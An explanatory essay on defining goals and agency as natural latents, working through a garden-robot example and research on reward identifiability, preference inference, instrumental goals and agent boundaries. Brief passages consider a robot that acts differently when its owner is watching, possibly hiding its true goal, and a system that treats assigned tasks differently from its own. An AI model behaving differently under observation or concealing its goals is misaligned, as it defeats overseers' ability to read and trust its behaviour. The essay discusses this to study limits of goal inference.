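If she watches until each chunk has 200 mornings, less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the sensor remain. The goal and sensor quality together are then very nearly a natural latent, and the goal alone no longer comes close to mediating between the chunks. More data makes the goal clearer but also brings more of the robot's other traits into the latent.

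The two conditions therefore pick out everything about a system that persists and is visible in its behavior, including its goal. A person's natural latent would also include her accent, her typing speed and her mistaken beliefs about the bus timetable.

### Contexts where every goal looks the same

On wet mornings the robot stays in its shed whatever its goal, so even after watching a hundred of them, the neighbor still has the full bit of uncertainty about the goal. If one chunk of mornings is all wet and the other all dry, the two chunks are independent and their natural latent is a constant, even though the robot has a goal throughout.

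Mixed chunks can fix this. Suppose each morning independently has a one-in-ten chance of being dry. A chunk of ten mornings leaves about 0.49 bits of uncertainty about the goal, mostly because more than a third of such chunks contain no dry morning. A chunk of a hundred leaves at most about 0.003 bits. So contexts that reveal nothing about the goal are harmless if each chunk also has enough contexts that reveal something.

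It is harder to tell two goals apart when they lead to the same behavior in every situation the observer has seen. A man who stays late at the office every evening may want to finish his work, or he may want to avoid going home. To find out which, the observer has to wait for an evening when the office is closed and the two goals would lead him to act differently.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to recover a system's reward function (a numerical score) from its behavior, have studied this problem in detail. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes all behavior optimal, so no behavior can rule it out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) contrasts a single fixed environment, where the true reward function is unidentifiable, with a setting where the learner can choose new environments and watch what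 the system does in each. A learner who can change where every action leads needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows. If the learner has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the one that looks most informative at each step is close to the best strategy.

Observing behavior in two environments is often enough to identify the reward function behind it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers systems that have the same rewards but differ in where their actions lead and how heavily they discount the future. If an observer knew the long-run value of each situation to one of these systems, she could work out its rewards from its behavior. In a single environment she doesn't know these values, and different guesses about them lead to different reward functions. But the reward function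 also has to fit the behavior she sees in the other environment, and usually only one does, up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect what the system prefers. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, for problems with a finite list of situations and actions, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if a certain matrix has high enough rank, which is easy to check.

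These results concern what an observer can learn from all the behavior together. Redundancy is a stronger requirement, because the observer must be able to learn the goal from each chunk by itself. If the first chunk comes entirely from one environment and the second entirely from another, the observer may be able to identify the reward function from both together but not from either alone. The reward function would then not be a natural latent over those chunks. To make it one, the observer would have to include behavior from both environments in each chunk.

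### A goal that changes

Suppose the owner has a 10 percent chance of switching the robot to the other bed on the first of every month. The neighbor can work out May's goal from ten mornings in May, but she is still left with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about June's. June's goal is a noisy copy of May's, and the two share 0.53 bits, so there is no exact natural latent apart from a constant. Goals a year apart share only about 0.003 bits. Over that span, a constant is almost exactly natural, and the robot has no goal under the definition.

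Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever one part of a system lasts while the rest gets scrambled. Over a week, a person's moods and errands might get scrambled while her plan to become a surgeon lasts. Chunks of her behavior a week apart would then share that plan, along with anything else about her that lasts, while chunks thirty years apart might share little except her temperament.

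This depends on a gap between the timescales of what changes quickly and what changes slowly. A person whose desires last anywhere from a minute to a decade has no such gap, so her natural latent would depend a lot on how far apart the chunks were.

The natural latent also depends on how the observer sorts behavior into chunks. Suppose the owner switches the robot once, from roses to tomatoes, about halfway through the summer. If the chunks are early summer and late summer, they show different goals. If the chunks are the odd-numbered days and the even-numbered days, each shows both goals and their order. The natural latent is then a history, "roses until mid-July and tomatoes after that", rather than a single goal. Neither chunk gives the exact date of the switch, so the neighbor would have to round it. The definition allows both ways of sorting the days.

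### Different behavior in one kind of context

Suppose the neighbor has heard that one robot in a hundred has a fault that makes it water the bed it is supposed to when its owner is away, but the other bed when its owner is at home. She takes ten mornings with the owner away as one chunk and ten with the owner at home as the other, and lets G be the bed the robot prefers when its owner is away.

G mediates exactly, since the two chunks are independent given G. The mornings when the owner is away determine G almost perfectly, and the mornings when the owner is at home leave about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it, because the robot may have the fault. This error is small, so G is a good approximate natural latent, but it is small only because the fault is rare. For a robot that has the fault, G predicts the wrong behavior on nearly every morning when the owner is at home. If half of all robots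 had the fault, the two chunks would be independent, and their only natural latent would be a constant.

She would do better to put both kinds of morning in each chunk. With ten of each kind, every chunk shows which bed the robot prefers when its owner is away and which it prefers when its owner is home. The natural latent is then this pair of preferences, which identifies a robot with the fault. This works only if she knows that the owner's presence matters, or if her chunks happen to include it often enough. If the owner is home one morning in a hundred, 90 percent of ten-morning chunks will contain no such morning.

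Even the pair doesn't determine what a faulty robot's goal is. Such a robot might water the tomatoes when it is alone and the roses when its owner is watching. It might have two goals, one for each situation. It might care only about the tomatoes and be hiding this, or it might aim to water whatever its owner doesn't expect to find watered later. All three explanations fit the same pair, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

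### What the observer already knows

So far the neighbor has been uncertain about the robot's goal. Suppose she reads the robot's settings and learns its whole policy. The first ten mornings then no longer help her predict the next ten. With no dependence left to explain, the only natural latent is a constant. The robot still waters the roses, but for her "the robot's goal" has only one possible value and adds nothing to what she already knows.

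The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the observer is confident but not certain. If she is 99 percent sure of the roses before she starts watching, the goal has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Two chunks of behavior can't share more information than that, so a constant is already a natural latent to within 0.08 bits. Because an error that looks small can be as large as the goal's entropy, the allowed error must be small compared with the observer's initial uncertainty.

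The latent also depends on which other robots she thinks are possible. Another neighbor believes the factory makes only two models, a rose robot that goes clockwise and a tomato robot that goes counterclockwise. For him the natural latent has two values instead of four, and goal and habit are the same variable. Both neighbors are watching the same robot, but the theorem about translation doesn't apply to them because they disagree about how likely various mornings are. He thinks half of all robots prefer the roses and go clockwise, and she thinks a quarter do.

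*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* similarly describes latents in general as particular to an environment. If the environment changes, an agent needs new latents to describe what it observes. Aliens who landed on Earth might not arrive with the concepts that are natural here, though according to the post they would probably pick some up by looking around. For goals, the environment includes the range of systems that an observer considers possible.

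Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that neither watching a system's behavior nor probing its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. The natural-latent definition avoids part of this problem. Two observers who start with different ranges of systems may get different latents, but once they agree on the range, its probabilities and the chunks, whether a variable is natural does not depend on their opinions.

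The best defense of the definition is that everyone is uncertain about something. In the AXRP podcast interview, Filan asked why anyone would need probabilities in a deterministic universe, where the initial conditions determine everything. Wentworth answered that an observer is part of the universe and can't know all of its initial conditions. One person has far too few atoms to record the state of all the others. Temperature depends on ignorance in the same way. Someone who knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas would learn nothing from a thermometer, but physicists don't conclude that temperature is unreal. If a person's goals are trivial only for an observer who knows her entire policy, and no such observer could exist, the objection is weak.

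This seems right for people, and probably for bacteria. It is less convincing for the garden robot, whose settings would fit on a card. The argument also shows only that every observer has some uncertainty, while the definition needs different observers to have roughly the same uncertainty. In physical systems, chaos often makes their uncertainty similar. Wentworth's example is a billiard table, where each collision roughly doubles any error in the direction of a ball, so people who begin with slightly different measurements are soon equally uncertain about where the balls are. Nothing similar happens to the two neighbors, who will come to agree about what kinds of robot exist only if they see a lot of robots.

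The definition also ignores how hard it is to work out what a system's equations imply. A computer can easily run the biologists' equations for *E. coli*, but according to Wentworth nobody can understand the cell just by looking at them. The biologists can therefore have the information they need and still be uncertain about the cell. Entropy doesn't measure this kind of uncertainty, because it treats anyone who knows the equations as also knowing all their consequences. As a result, the definition leaves out one of the main reasons people find goals useful, which is that thinking about a goal is easier than simulating the whole system. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* offers an alternative that uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, and so needs no range of possible systems.

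Another, simpler way to keep the goal from becoming trivial is to treat it as a variable that takes different values for different robots. The neighbor who has read the settings knows the value for this robot, but not for the one that the family across the road has just ordered. She can learn the new robot's bed by watching it for ten mornings.

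## Telling goals apart from beliefs, abilities and habits

A natural latent mixes a person's goal with her beliefs, abilities and habits, as it mixed the pond robot's goal with its route. Watching her for longer is not enough to separate the goal from the rest.

### One policy, many goals

Imagine three robots that water the roses every morning. The first assigns a score of +1 to watering the roses and −1 to watering the tomatoes, and picks the action with the highest score. The second has the scores reversed, but a bug makes it pick the lowest. The third has no scores, only an instruction to go to the roses. A neighbor could watch them for years without finding any difference in their behavior.

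Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They split a system into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π wants to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, where p(R) = π.

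Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Every explanation of a system's behavior has an alternative that fits the same behavior, in which the system has the opposite goal and chooses the actions that serve it worst. In fact, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and always follows that policy.

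Choosing the simplest explanation of behavior does not pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a trivial pair takes only a few more lines of code than the policy. One such pair combines a planner that always follows the policy with a reward function of zero. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else with a planner that takes the next action with the highest reward. These trivial pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity also fails to rule out the mirror image of the true pair, in which a woman running for a train hates trains and is terrible at avoiding them. Nobody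 believes that explanation, but it is about as simple as the true one because it needs only two extra minus signs.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the right answer is one character long. The result holds for languages that can express operations like "negate" and "take the maximum" briefly, as ordinary languages can.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it would have to include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. The mirror image is the more serious difficulty, because it has a proof and doesn't depend on how complicated people are.

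People still often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions not learned from observation, such as that most people are reasonably good at getting what they want. An observer's assumptions matter even if two explanations predict the same behavior forever. For example, a helpful gardener who thought the robot's owner hated roses would dig them up.

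### When the observer knows how the system plans

Even if the observer knows what kind of planner the system has, and so can rule out backward planning, she may still be unable to identify the reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains unknown for several kinds of data. They assume a known type of planner and unlimited data from one fixed environment with finitely many situations and actions.

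If the planner is optimal and sometimes takes each of the best actions, its policy reveals which actions are best in each situation and nothing more about the rewards. A noisy planner that takes better actions more often, according to a known formula, reveals more, because its mistakes show how much better one action is than another. But two kinds of ambiguity remain even then. One is potential shaping, which replaces R with

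R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, γ the rate at which the system discounts the future, and Φ any function of the situation. Let Φ be higher the closer the robot is to the roses. The new reward function pays the robot for approaching the roses and charges it for moving away. Over the long run, these payments add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so they give it no reason to act differently. Its policy can't show whether it values being near the roses or only watering them.

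The other ambiguity concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a path leads to the roses half the time and to the tomatoes the other half. Rewards of +1 for the roses and −1 for the tomatoes make the path worth zero on average, and so do rewards of −100 and +100. If the owner then changes the path so that it leads to the roses 90 percent of the time, its average value is 0.8 under the first pair of rewards and −80 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward function that fits perfectly in the old environment may assign actions any value in the new one when their results change in this way.

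Some of this ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to copy the system's best behavior in the same environment, because any reward function with the same best actions will do. Data from several environments can also narrow the possibilities, as in the inverse reinforcement learning results described earlier. Backward planning is harder to rule out. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, more environments may not help, because the planner and its mirror image can make the same choices in all of them.

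### Two names for the same latent

Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents are unique up to relabeling. This uniqueness doesn't determine what the labels mean, so it isn't enough to distinguish goals from beliefs, abilities and habits.

Suppose Alice thinks every robot wants to water the bed it waters, while Bob thinks every robot hates the bed it waters and plans backward. They make identical predictions, and both their latents are natural. The translation theorem fully applies, and it maps Alice's "wants the roses" to Bob's "hates the roses and plans backward". Alice and Bob therefore agree about which robots are alike but disagree about what each robot wants.

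Suppose Dana isn't sure whether a robot plans forward or backward. If she thinks the two are equally likely, whatever the robot's goal, even a thousand mornings of observation leave her with a full bit of uncertainty about the goal. The bed it waters is still a natural latent, but its goal is not. If she thinks only one robot in a hundred plans backward, she is left with h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits, of uncertainty, and the goal is approximately natural. She gets this result because she assumed from the start that robots are usually competent. The natural latent conditions can use a normative assumption like this one, but they don't provide it.

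### Splitting the latent into components

A natural latent may have parts that an observer can find separately. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes looking for components of a summary that are natural over different physical chunks of a system. Wentworth's example is an electronic circuit, which people represent as separate wires and transistors. He says this method can pick out a particular way of dividing the summary "to some extent".

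The method works well for the robot by the pond. The neighbor can tell which bed the robot has been watering by comparing the moisture in the soil in May and June, and which way it goes around the pond by comparing the worn grass in those two months. The property of being "regular", which combined the bed and the route, doesn't show in the soil alone or in the grass alone, so the method rejects it.

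The neighbor now has two sensible components, but she still can't tell which one is the goal, since the owner might want a worn path. One clue might be how many kinds of behavior a component affects. A woman's typing speed affects only her typing, while her campaign to get her sister elected affects her typing, her spending and where she goes on Saturdays. This could help separate goals from narrow habits, but it is less useful for separating them from beliefs or temperament. Someone who thinks the economy is about to collapse will also type, spend and travel differently.

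### Changing beliefs and abilities

A more direct approach is to change everything except the goal and see what stays the same. Suppose a robot wants to water the roses, but its map has the rose and tomato beds swapped, so it waters the tomatoes every day. A second robot has a correct map and waters the tomatoes because it wants to. If the neighbor gives both robots correct maps, the first will switch to the roses while the second keeps watering the tomatoes.

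Abilities can also be hard to tell apart from goals. A father who always loses at chess to his young daughter may be a poor player, or he may want her to win. If he takes lessons, starts beating his friends and still loses to her, he probably wants her to win.

This idea fits the natural latent conditions. Suppose a workshop resets the pond robot's route at random after every ten mornings but leaves its goal unchanged. The habit differs in each ten-morning chunk, and the route in one chunk doesn't help predict the route in the next. The chunks share only the goal, so the goal by itself is a natural latent.

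An experimenter who tries to separate an agent's goal from its beliefs by changing the beliefs has to know that the change leaves the goal alone. That is easy enough for a robot with separate settings for each. It can be very hard for people, because telling someone something new may change what they want as well as what they believe. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that human goals are underdetermined and open to manipulation, and it finds no principled line between giving someone information and manipulating them. Without such a line, an experimenter can't be sure that she has changed only a person's beliefs.

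These experiments also can't rule out a robot that hates the roses and plans backward. It would follow a swapped map to the tomatoes and a corrected map to the roses, exactly as a robot that likes the roses and plans forward does. Changing maps therefore separates goals from beliefs only if we already assume that the robot plans forward.

### Recovering beliefs from a known goal

The opposite problem, inferring what a system knows about the world, has a better solution if an observer can choose the system's goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this inference is possible for agents that can handle a wide range of multi-step goals.

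Say the garden has a sticky gate, and the observer wants to know how often the robot expects it to open. She asks the robot to press a green or a red button and then try the gate 100 times. The robot succeeds if it pressed green and the gate opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the gate opens more than k times. A competent robot presses the button that makes success more likely. The observer repeats this with different values of k. If the robot switches from red to green when k is around 70, the gate must open about 70 percent of the time.

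Let P be the true probability of some result, n the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. But Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover nothing about these probabilities from an agent that only pursues goals for its next step, even if the agent is optimal.

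The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and lives in a finite world with fixed rules where it can get from any situation to any other. In experiments with 20 situations and five actions, the method still recovered the rules with a low average error when the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see everything, provided that δ is below one half. This implies that an observer can learn how the world works from an agent's choices even if every situation looks the same to the agent, because the observer states the goals in terms of the real situations and the agent can reach a goal without knowing it.

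Richens and colleagues explain that planning finds a policy from a world and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a world and a policy, and their method finds the world from a goal and a policy. Someone who meets an unfamiliar system has only its policy and must find both its goal and its picture of the world, which their method doesn't do. The method also recovers facts about the real world, which the agent may not use in its planning, though a variant recovers the agent's own beliefs if it acts competently as judged by those beliefs.

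The theorem might still help indirectly. If a system succeeds at almost any task people give it, it can plan forward. People could use those tasks to measure its beliefs, then use the results to interpret what it does when nobody has given it a goal. The backward-planning explanation would then look very contrived, since the system would have to plan well for other people and perversely for itself. But these results would not rule out a system that had learned to treat assigned tasks differently from its own.

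### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behavior. If she could look inside the robots, she could tell at once which one has no scores, because the other two each have a number attached to each bed and a step that picks the highest or the lowest number.

She may then wonder whether those two ever differed much. Engineers often build machines that pick the option with the lowest number, and they call the numbers costs, but nobody says that such a machine hates what it does. To say that a robot really hates the roses, the observer needs evidence that the number affects something besides its choice of bed. For example, the robot might sound an alarm whenever the number is low, or learn to avoid whatever happened just before. If the same number appears in the robot's choices, alarms and learning, it might be a natural latent over those parts of the machine, and its roles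 there would give her grounds for calling it a desire or an aversion.

Inspecting a system's parts is the most promising way to distinguish its goals from other explanations of its behavior, but it requires a way to find the right parts. In a large neural network, nobody has labeled the parts that score outcomes. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes how networks represent structure in their environment as a "much more wide open" question than the study of physical systems. Richens and colleagues note that when researchers train a tool to extract a model of the world from a network's activations, it can be unclear whether the model was in the network, in the tool or partly in both. A tool for extracting goals could have the same problem.

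### Means and ends

Most of what people try to do is a means to something else. A woman who buys cocoa powder to bake a cake has an instrumental goal, getting the cocoa, and a more final one, baking the cake. Instrumental goals may be better candidates for natural latents, because the same ones recur in many plans.

Wentworth and Lorell explain how this might work in *What is a Tool?* (2024). People leave gaps in their plans to fill in later. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas, for example, chooses the main roads first and leaves the gas stops for later. Similar gaps appear in many different plans, and a tool is something that makes a cluster of similar gaps easy to fill, as a screwdriver does for plans that involve screws. People can often understand what an unfamiliar object is for after seeing it used only once or twice, which suggests that they already shared the relevant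 cluster.

Thousands of people with unrelated goals, beliefs and habits need to remove screws. An observer who compares these episodes already has the kind of variation that had to be created in the robot's workshop, and the episodes share the subproblem. Wentworth and Lorell have part of an argument that different minds would form the same clusters from the same gaps in their plans. They say it is "a wide-open problem" whether different minds would leave the same gaps. New tools also change the clusters, since people with screwdrivers make more plans that involve screws.

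A goal that every system shares can't be an informative latent of one system's behavior. If all robots need to recharge, an observer already knows that any particular robot does, so "wants to recharge" is a constant. "Recharging" might still be natural as a category that different observers use to sort episodes of behavior. The recurrence of instrumental goals is therefore better evidence that minds share concepts of goals than that an observer can identify one individual's goal.

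Instrumental goals also come with unstated limits. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024) gives the example of someone who goes out to buy yogurt but doesn't want to spend all her savings or die on the way. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025) traces these limits to the rest of the plan. A baker who cares only about one cake needs the oven to stay intact while he is out buying cocoa, but won't mind if it melts after the cake is done. A restaurant chef who doesn't know tomorrow's orders has to leave enough clean plates, counter space and money to make almost anything.

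Wentworth hopes that roughly the same limits appear in the instrumental goals of systems with very different final goals, so that a system could respect those limits without a final goal of its own. A reader objected that such a system would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth answered that it would do this only if it didn't usually interfere with other subgoals. His answer depends on the limits being similar across final goals, and he acknowledged that he did not yet have the right formal definition.

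Knowing a person's instrumental goal exactly may reveal little about their final goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may love ice cream but choose vegetables for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. They prove that a standard way of learning rewards from choices can confuse instrumental goals with final ones. If people choose partly by what they expect to happen later, and each choice is between single steps from the same situation, the method learns how promising a situation is instead of how rewarding it is.

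Even a slight confusion can be disastrous. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary situation worth 0, passes through a chore worth −1, collects a large payoff and then waits again. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the payoff is 1,000. Going around the cycle then earns about 9.8 per step. But suppose the learned reward function scores the chore at 50 because it leads to the payoff. By that measure, staying at the chore forever earns 50 per step, while going around earns about 10. The agent therefore stays at the chore, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

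## What makes something an agent, and where the agent ends

The neighbor took for granted that the garden robot was an agent, and she knew where it ended and which of its movements counted as behavior. Someone who looks at a dish of bacteria, a law firm or a running computer program knows less of this at the outset. Ideally, we could derive both the category "agent" and the boundaries of each agent from the data, as we can with the temperature of a gas.

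### What bacteria and law firms would have to share

A species of tree shows how a category can be a natural latent. Botanists can estimate the typical genome of whitebark pine from either of two stands, so the genome is redundant over the stands. Someone who knows the genome and the local conditions learns little about the trees in one stand by inspecting those in the other, so the genome also mediates. Long before anyone could read DNA, botanists could tell that trees had to carry something of this kind. An observer can therefore have good evidence that a natural latent exists without knowing its value.

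For "agent", the two stands might be a batch of bacteria and law firms and a batch of people and computer programs. Redundancy would require a biologist who had studied only the first batch and a psychologist who had studied only the second to reach the same general account of how goals, information and action fit together. Mediation would require that account to explain everything the batches share. But bacteria and people both have ribosomes, and law firms consist of people. Unless the observer already knows such facts, the natural latent has to include them, along with whatever agents have in common as agents.

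The category could also work as a label on a single system and explain why certain traits go together. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight: the range of options a system has, its influence, its coherence over time, its tendency to preserve itself, and four aspects of how it adapts (speed, effectiveness, robustness, and whether it can take on new goals). Suppose half of the systems an observer meets are agents, and each test for a trait comes out positive for 90 percent of agents and 10 percent of other systems. If the tests are independent given the label, any five of them leave only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the label, which makes "agent" nearly a natural latent over two sets of five tests.

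Real systems can have more of one agentic trait than another. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the Go program AlphaGo is more coherent than a human but has far fewer options, and that a GPS navigator is somewhat goal-directed but does nothing to preserve itself. If the traits vary separately like this, and both sets of tests cover all of them, the natural latent is the system's whole profile of traits, because a yes-or-no label would leave out much of what the two sets share.

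### Why there might be one category

The best argument for a single category is that evolution and training are both forms of selection, and similar selection pressures might produce similar features in organisms and neural networks, whatever the system is made of. One candidate is modularity, where a system's parts interact much more within groups than between them. Wentworth told AXRP that modularity turns up consistently in organisms and seems to in neural networks. He also said that researchers lack a good measure of it, and that theorems about a poor measure would need many assumptions and prove little.

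*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a firmer result about knowledge of cause and effect. It considers an agent that acts optimally under every mixture of local changes to its environment. For almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, an observer who knows all of these optimal policies can recover the causal structure of everything that affects the agent's success. Any system, whether a cell or a company, that was selected to cope with enough changes would therefore have to encode a causal model. No real cell or company comes close to acting optimally under every change, so the theorem describes an ideal that they might approach.

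Wentworth treats agency as a matter of degree. He expects a human to be closer to an ideal agent than *E. coli* is, and both to be much closer than a rock. On this view the category needs no sharp boundary, just as no real gas has to be perfectly ideal. He also described "agency" as a name for a cluster of concepts, including optimization, intelligence and models of the world, which researchers will have to define together. Newton could be confident that he had the right concepts of force, mass and acceleration because a simple equation related them, but nobody has found such an equation for agency.

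The other argument is that thinking of systems such as *E. coli*, markets and neural networks as agents makes them easier to predict. Something about these systems must explain why this helps, but it could be different in each case.

### What the objections deny

One skeptic argues that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is rather than what people find convenient. The skeptic compares agency to personal identity as understood by Derek Parfit, who held that there is no deep fact about whether someone is the same person as before, beyond the facts about how memories, plans and character carry over. On Parfit's view, "same person" is a useful summary of those facts that can fail in unusual cases. The skeptic thinks "agent" similarly summarizes facts about how a system makes decisions.

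Most of this could be true even if "agent" is a natural latent, since temperature is also a summary of other facts. The skeptic's specific disagreement with the natural-latent claim is over whether a summary that works between humans also works for AI systems. If it doesn't, redundancy fails, because studying programs would not lead an observer to the account she would have reached by studying people.

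The skeptic also rejects the idea, usually argued from the coherence theorems, that real agents are imperfect utility maximizers. Suppose someone prefers being a good writer to being a bad one, but has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. She can keep other traders from exploiting her by accepting a trade only if she strictly prefers what she would get to what she has. Selection against exploitable agents therefore doesn't have to produce agents with utility functions. This removes one feature that agents were supposed to share, though a reader replied that many accounts of agency never relied on it.

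In a conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto raised an objection that applies to natural abstractions in general. He argued that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule would apparently have no use for it. Wentworth answered that the molecule's motion is chaotic, so without extraordinarily precise measurements, only pressure, volume and temperature would help even that person predict where it will be much later. Soto pointed out that the summary then depends on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed.

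He still expected observers to converge, because capable ones can extend their senses, as people did by building thermal cameras to detect infrared light. Observers who don't yet know what they will need, like a player who finds out how to win only halfway through a game, also have reason to learn concepts that are useful for many purposes. Soto found this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument. Soto holds that agency depends on the observer in the same way, since an agent is whatever an observer finds it useful to model as having intentions.

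On this view, "agent" would not be natural for every possible observer. This leaves open whether observers who can measure the same things would agree on the concept. The translation theorem applies only to observers who agree about the observables, so a bacterium-sized creature and an astronomer might have different concepts of an agent without contradicting it.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise the broadest objection. They argue that four conditions for agency, taken from earlier work, each depend on a choice: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. Niels Bohr's example of an unclear boundary was a person holding a stick, which an observer might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Goals can be assigned just as freely. A broken thermostat that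 always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts. Together, these choices make up a reference frame, and without one there is no answer to whether a thermostat is an agent.

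Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to future work. They argue persuasively that an observer has to choose a frame, but less persuasively that the choice is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame, but it isn't arbitrary, because physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. The frames for agency may have no such rules. Abel and colleagues do suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would rule out attributing a goal to a rock.

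A natural latent also needs a frame, because it depends on the observables, the chunks and the range of possible systems. So the defensible claim is that observers with similar frames would find the same category. This is an empirical question, and apparently nobody has tried to estimate the mediation and redundancy errors for "agent" over any real collection of systems. For now, the evidence favors viewing "agent" as a loose cluster of related traits rather than one clean variable.

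### Markov blankets

The edges of a particular agent might be easier to find than the category. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates what is inside it from what is outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) · P(outside | blanket).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston is well known for using Markov blankets to represent the boundaries of agents. A bacterium's blanket would include the sensors that carry influence inward and the motors that carry influence outward by turning its tails. Someone who knows the state of the sensors and motors can learn nothing more about the chemistry inside by observing the water outside.

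The Markov blanket equation is the mediation condition, with the inside and the outside as the two observables. It has no counterpart to the redundancy condition, so it is far too easy to satisfy. Every variable in a causal network has a blanket, and so do a bucket of gravel, Maya, and Maya together with her phone. So having a blanket can't be enough to make something an agent, though it might be necessary.

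*Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that casts doubt on whether an agent that moves must even have a Markov blanket. A physicist's model of a garden has variables for places, such as the temperature at each spot at each moment. When a robot leaves its shed in the garden, it turns left or right depending on what its sensor detects. The variable for a spot on the left-hand path at 7:05 is inside the robot on some mornings and outside it on others, so no fixed list of variables contains the robot and nothing else. The physicist could add a variable that follows the robot, but she would already need to know what the robot was.

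Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any random variable and need not be a fixed set of nodes in the model. For example, "the temperature at the robot's surface" is a valid variable even though the surface moves. But he conceded that anyone who uses it is assuming where the agent is. Another participant added that variables defined this way may no longer fit into the model's causal network, which makes it hard to say which are inputs and which are outputs.

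*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) builds the moving boundary into the model. Each small element has a hidden label that places it inside an object, on the object's boundary or outside. The labels can change over time, but an element can't go from the inside to the outside without passing through the boundary. An algorithm infers the labels from the data. This makes the boundary a latent variable in the ordinary sense, although the method doesn't require it to be redundant. Finding blankets is NP-hard even when nothing moves, so no known method is fast in every case.

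### A program that looks for agents

Gunnar Zarncke wrote a program for unsupervised agent discovery, or finding agents in raw data without labels. It first discards variables that rarely change. Then it measures how much information each pair of variables shares and groups the variables that share the most into a chosen number of clusters. It tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak of ε bits, since a perfectly sealed agent could never learn anything. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer clusters. Once they succeed, it sorts each cluster's variables into sensors, actuators and internal states.

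Zarncke tried this approach on a simulation of simple controllers that share an environment. The program needed a lot of data and misclassified variables that changed only rarely, so Zarncke redesigned the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. This makes the simulation an easy test, because many important features of real agents, such as what they do in an emergency, show up rarely.

The program also tended to merge agents, quickly joining controllers that shared resources or interacted in other ways. Merging is likely because the program reduces the number of clusters when a test fails, which always makes the clusters larger. It would probably treat Maya and her phone as a single agent. It also counted a set of solar panels as one agent, even though they stood apart, because they all responded to sunlight in exactly the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but later decided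 that it made sense.

A natural latent might not make the same mistakes. Suppose two panels' readings depend only on the sunlight. If each panel's readings are one observable, their natural latent is the sunlight, at whatever precision the panels record it, because either panel reveals it and the panels are independent given it. So the natural latent explains the panels' similarity by a common cause, which gives no reason to call them one object. But this result depends partly on the observer having already divided the readings into two panels.

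She could do without that division by comparing all the June readings with all the July readings. Suppose each panel is equally likely to be clean or dusty all summer, independently of the other. For someone who knows the weather, the two months then share two bits, one for each panel's dust. One bit shows only in the first panel's readings and the other only in the second's, so she has a reason to count two panels. If the panels never differ in any way, her data give her no such reason, and she would have to cover one panel and see how the readings changed.

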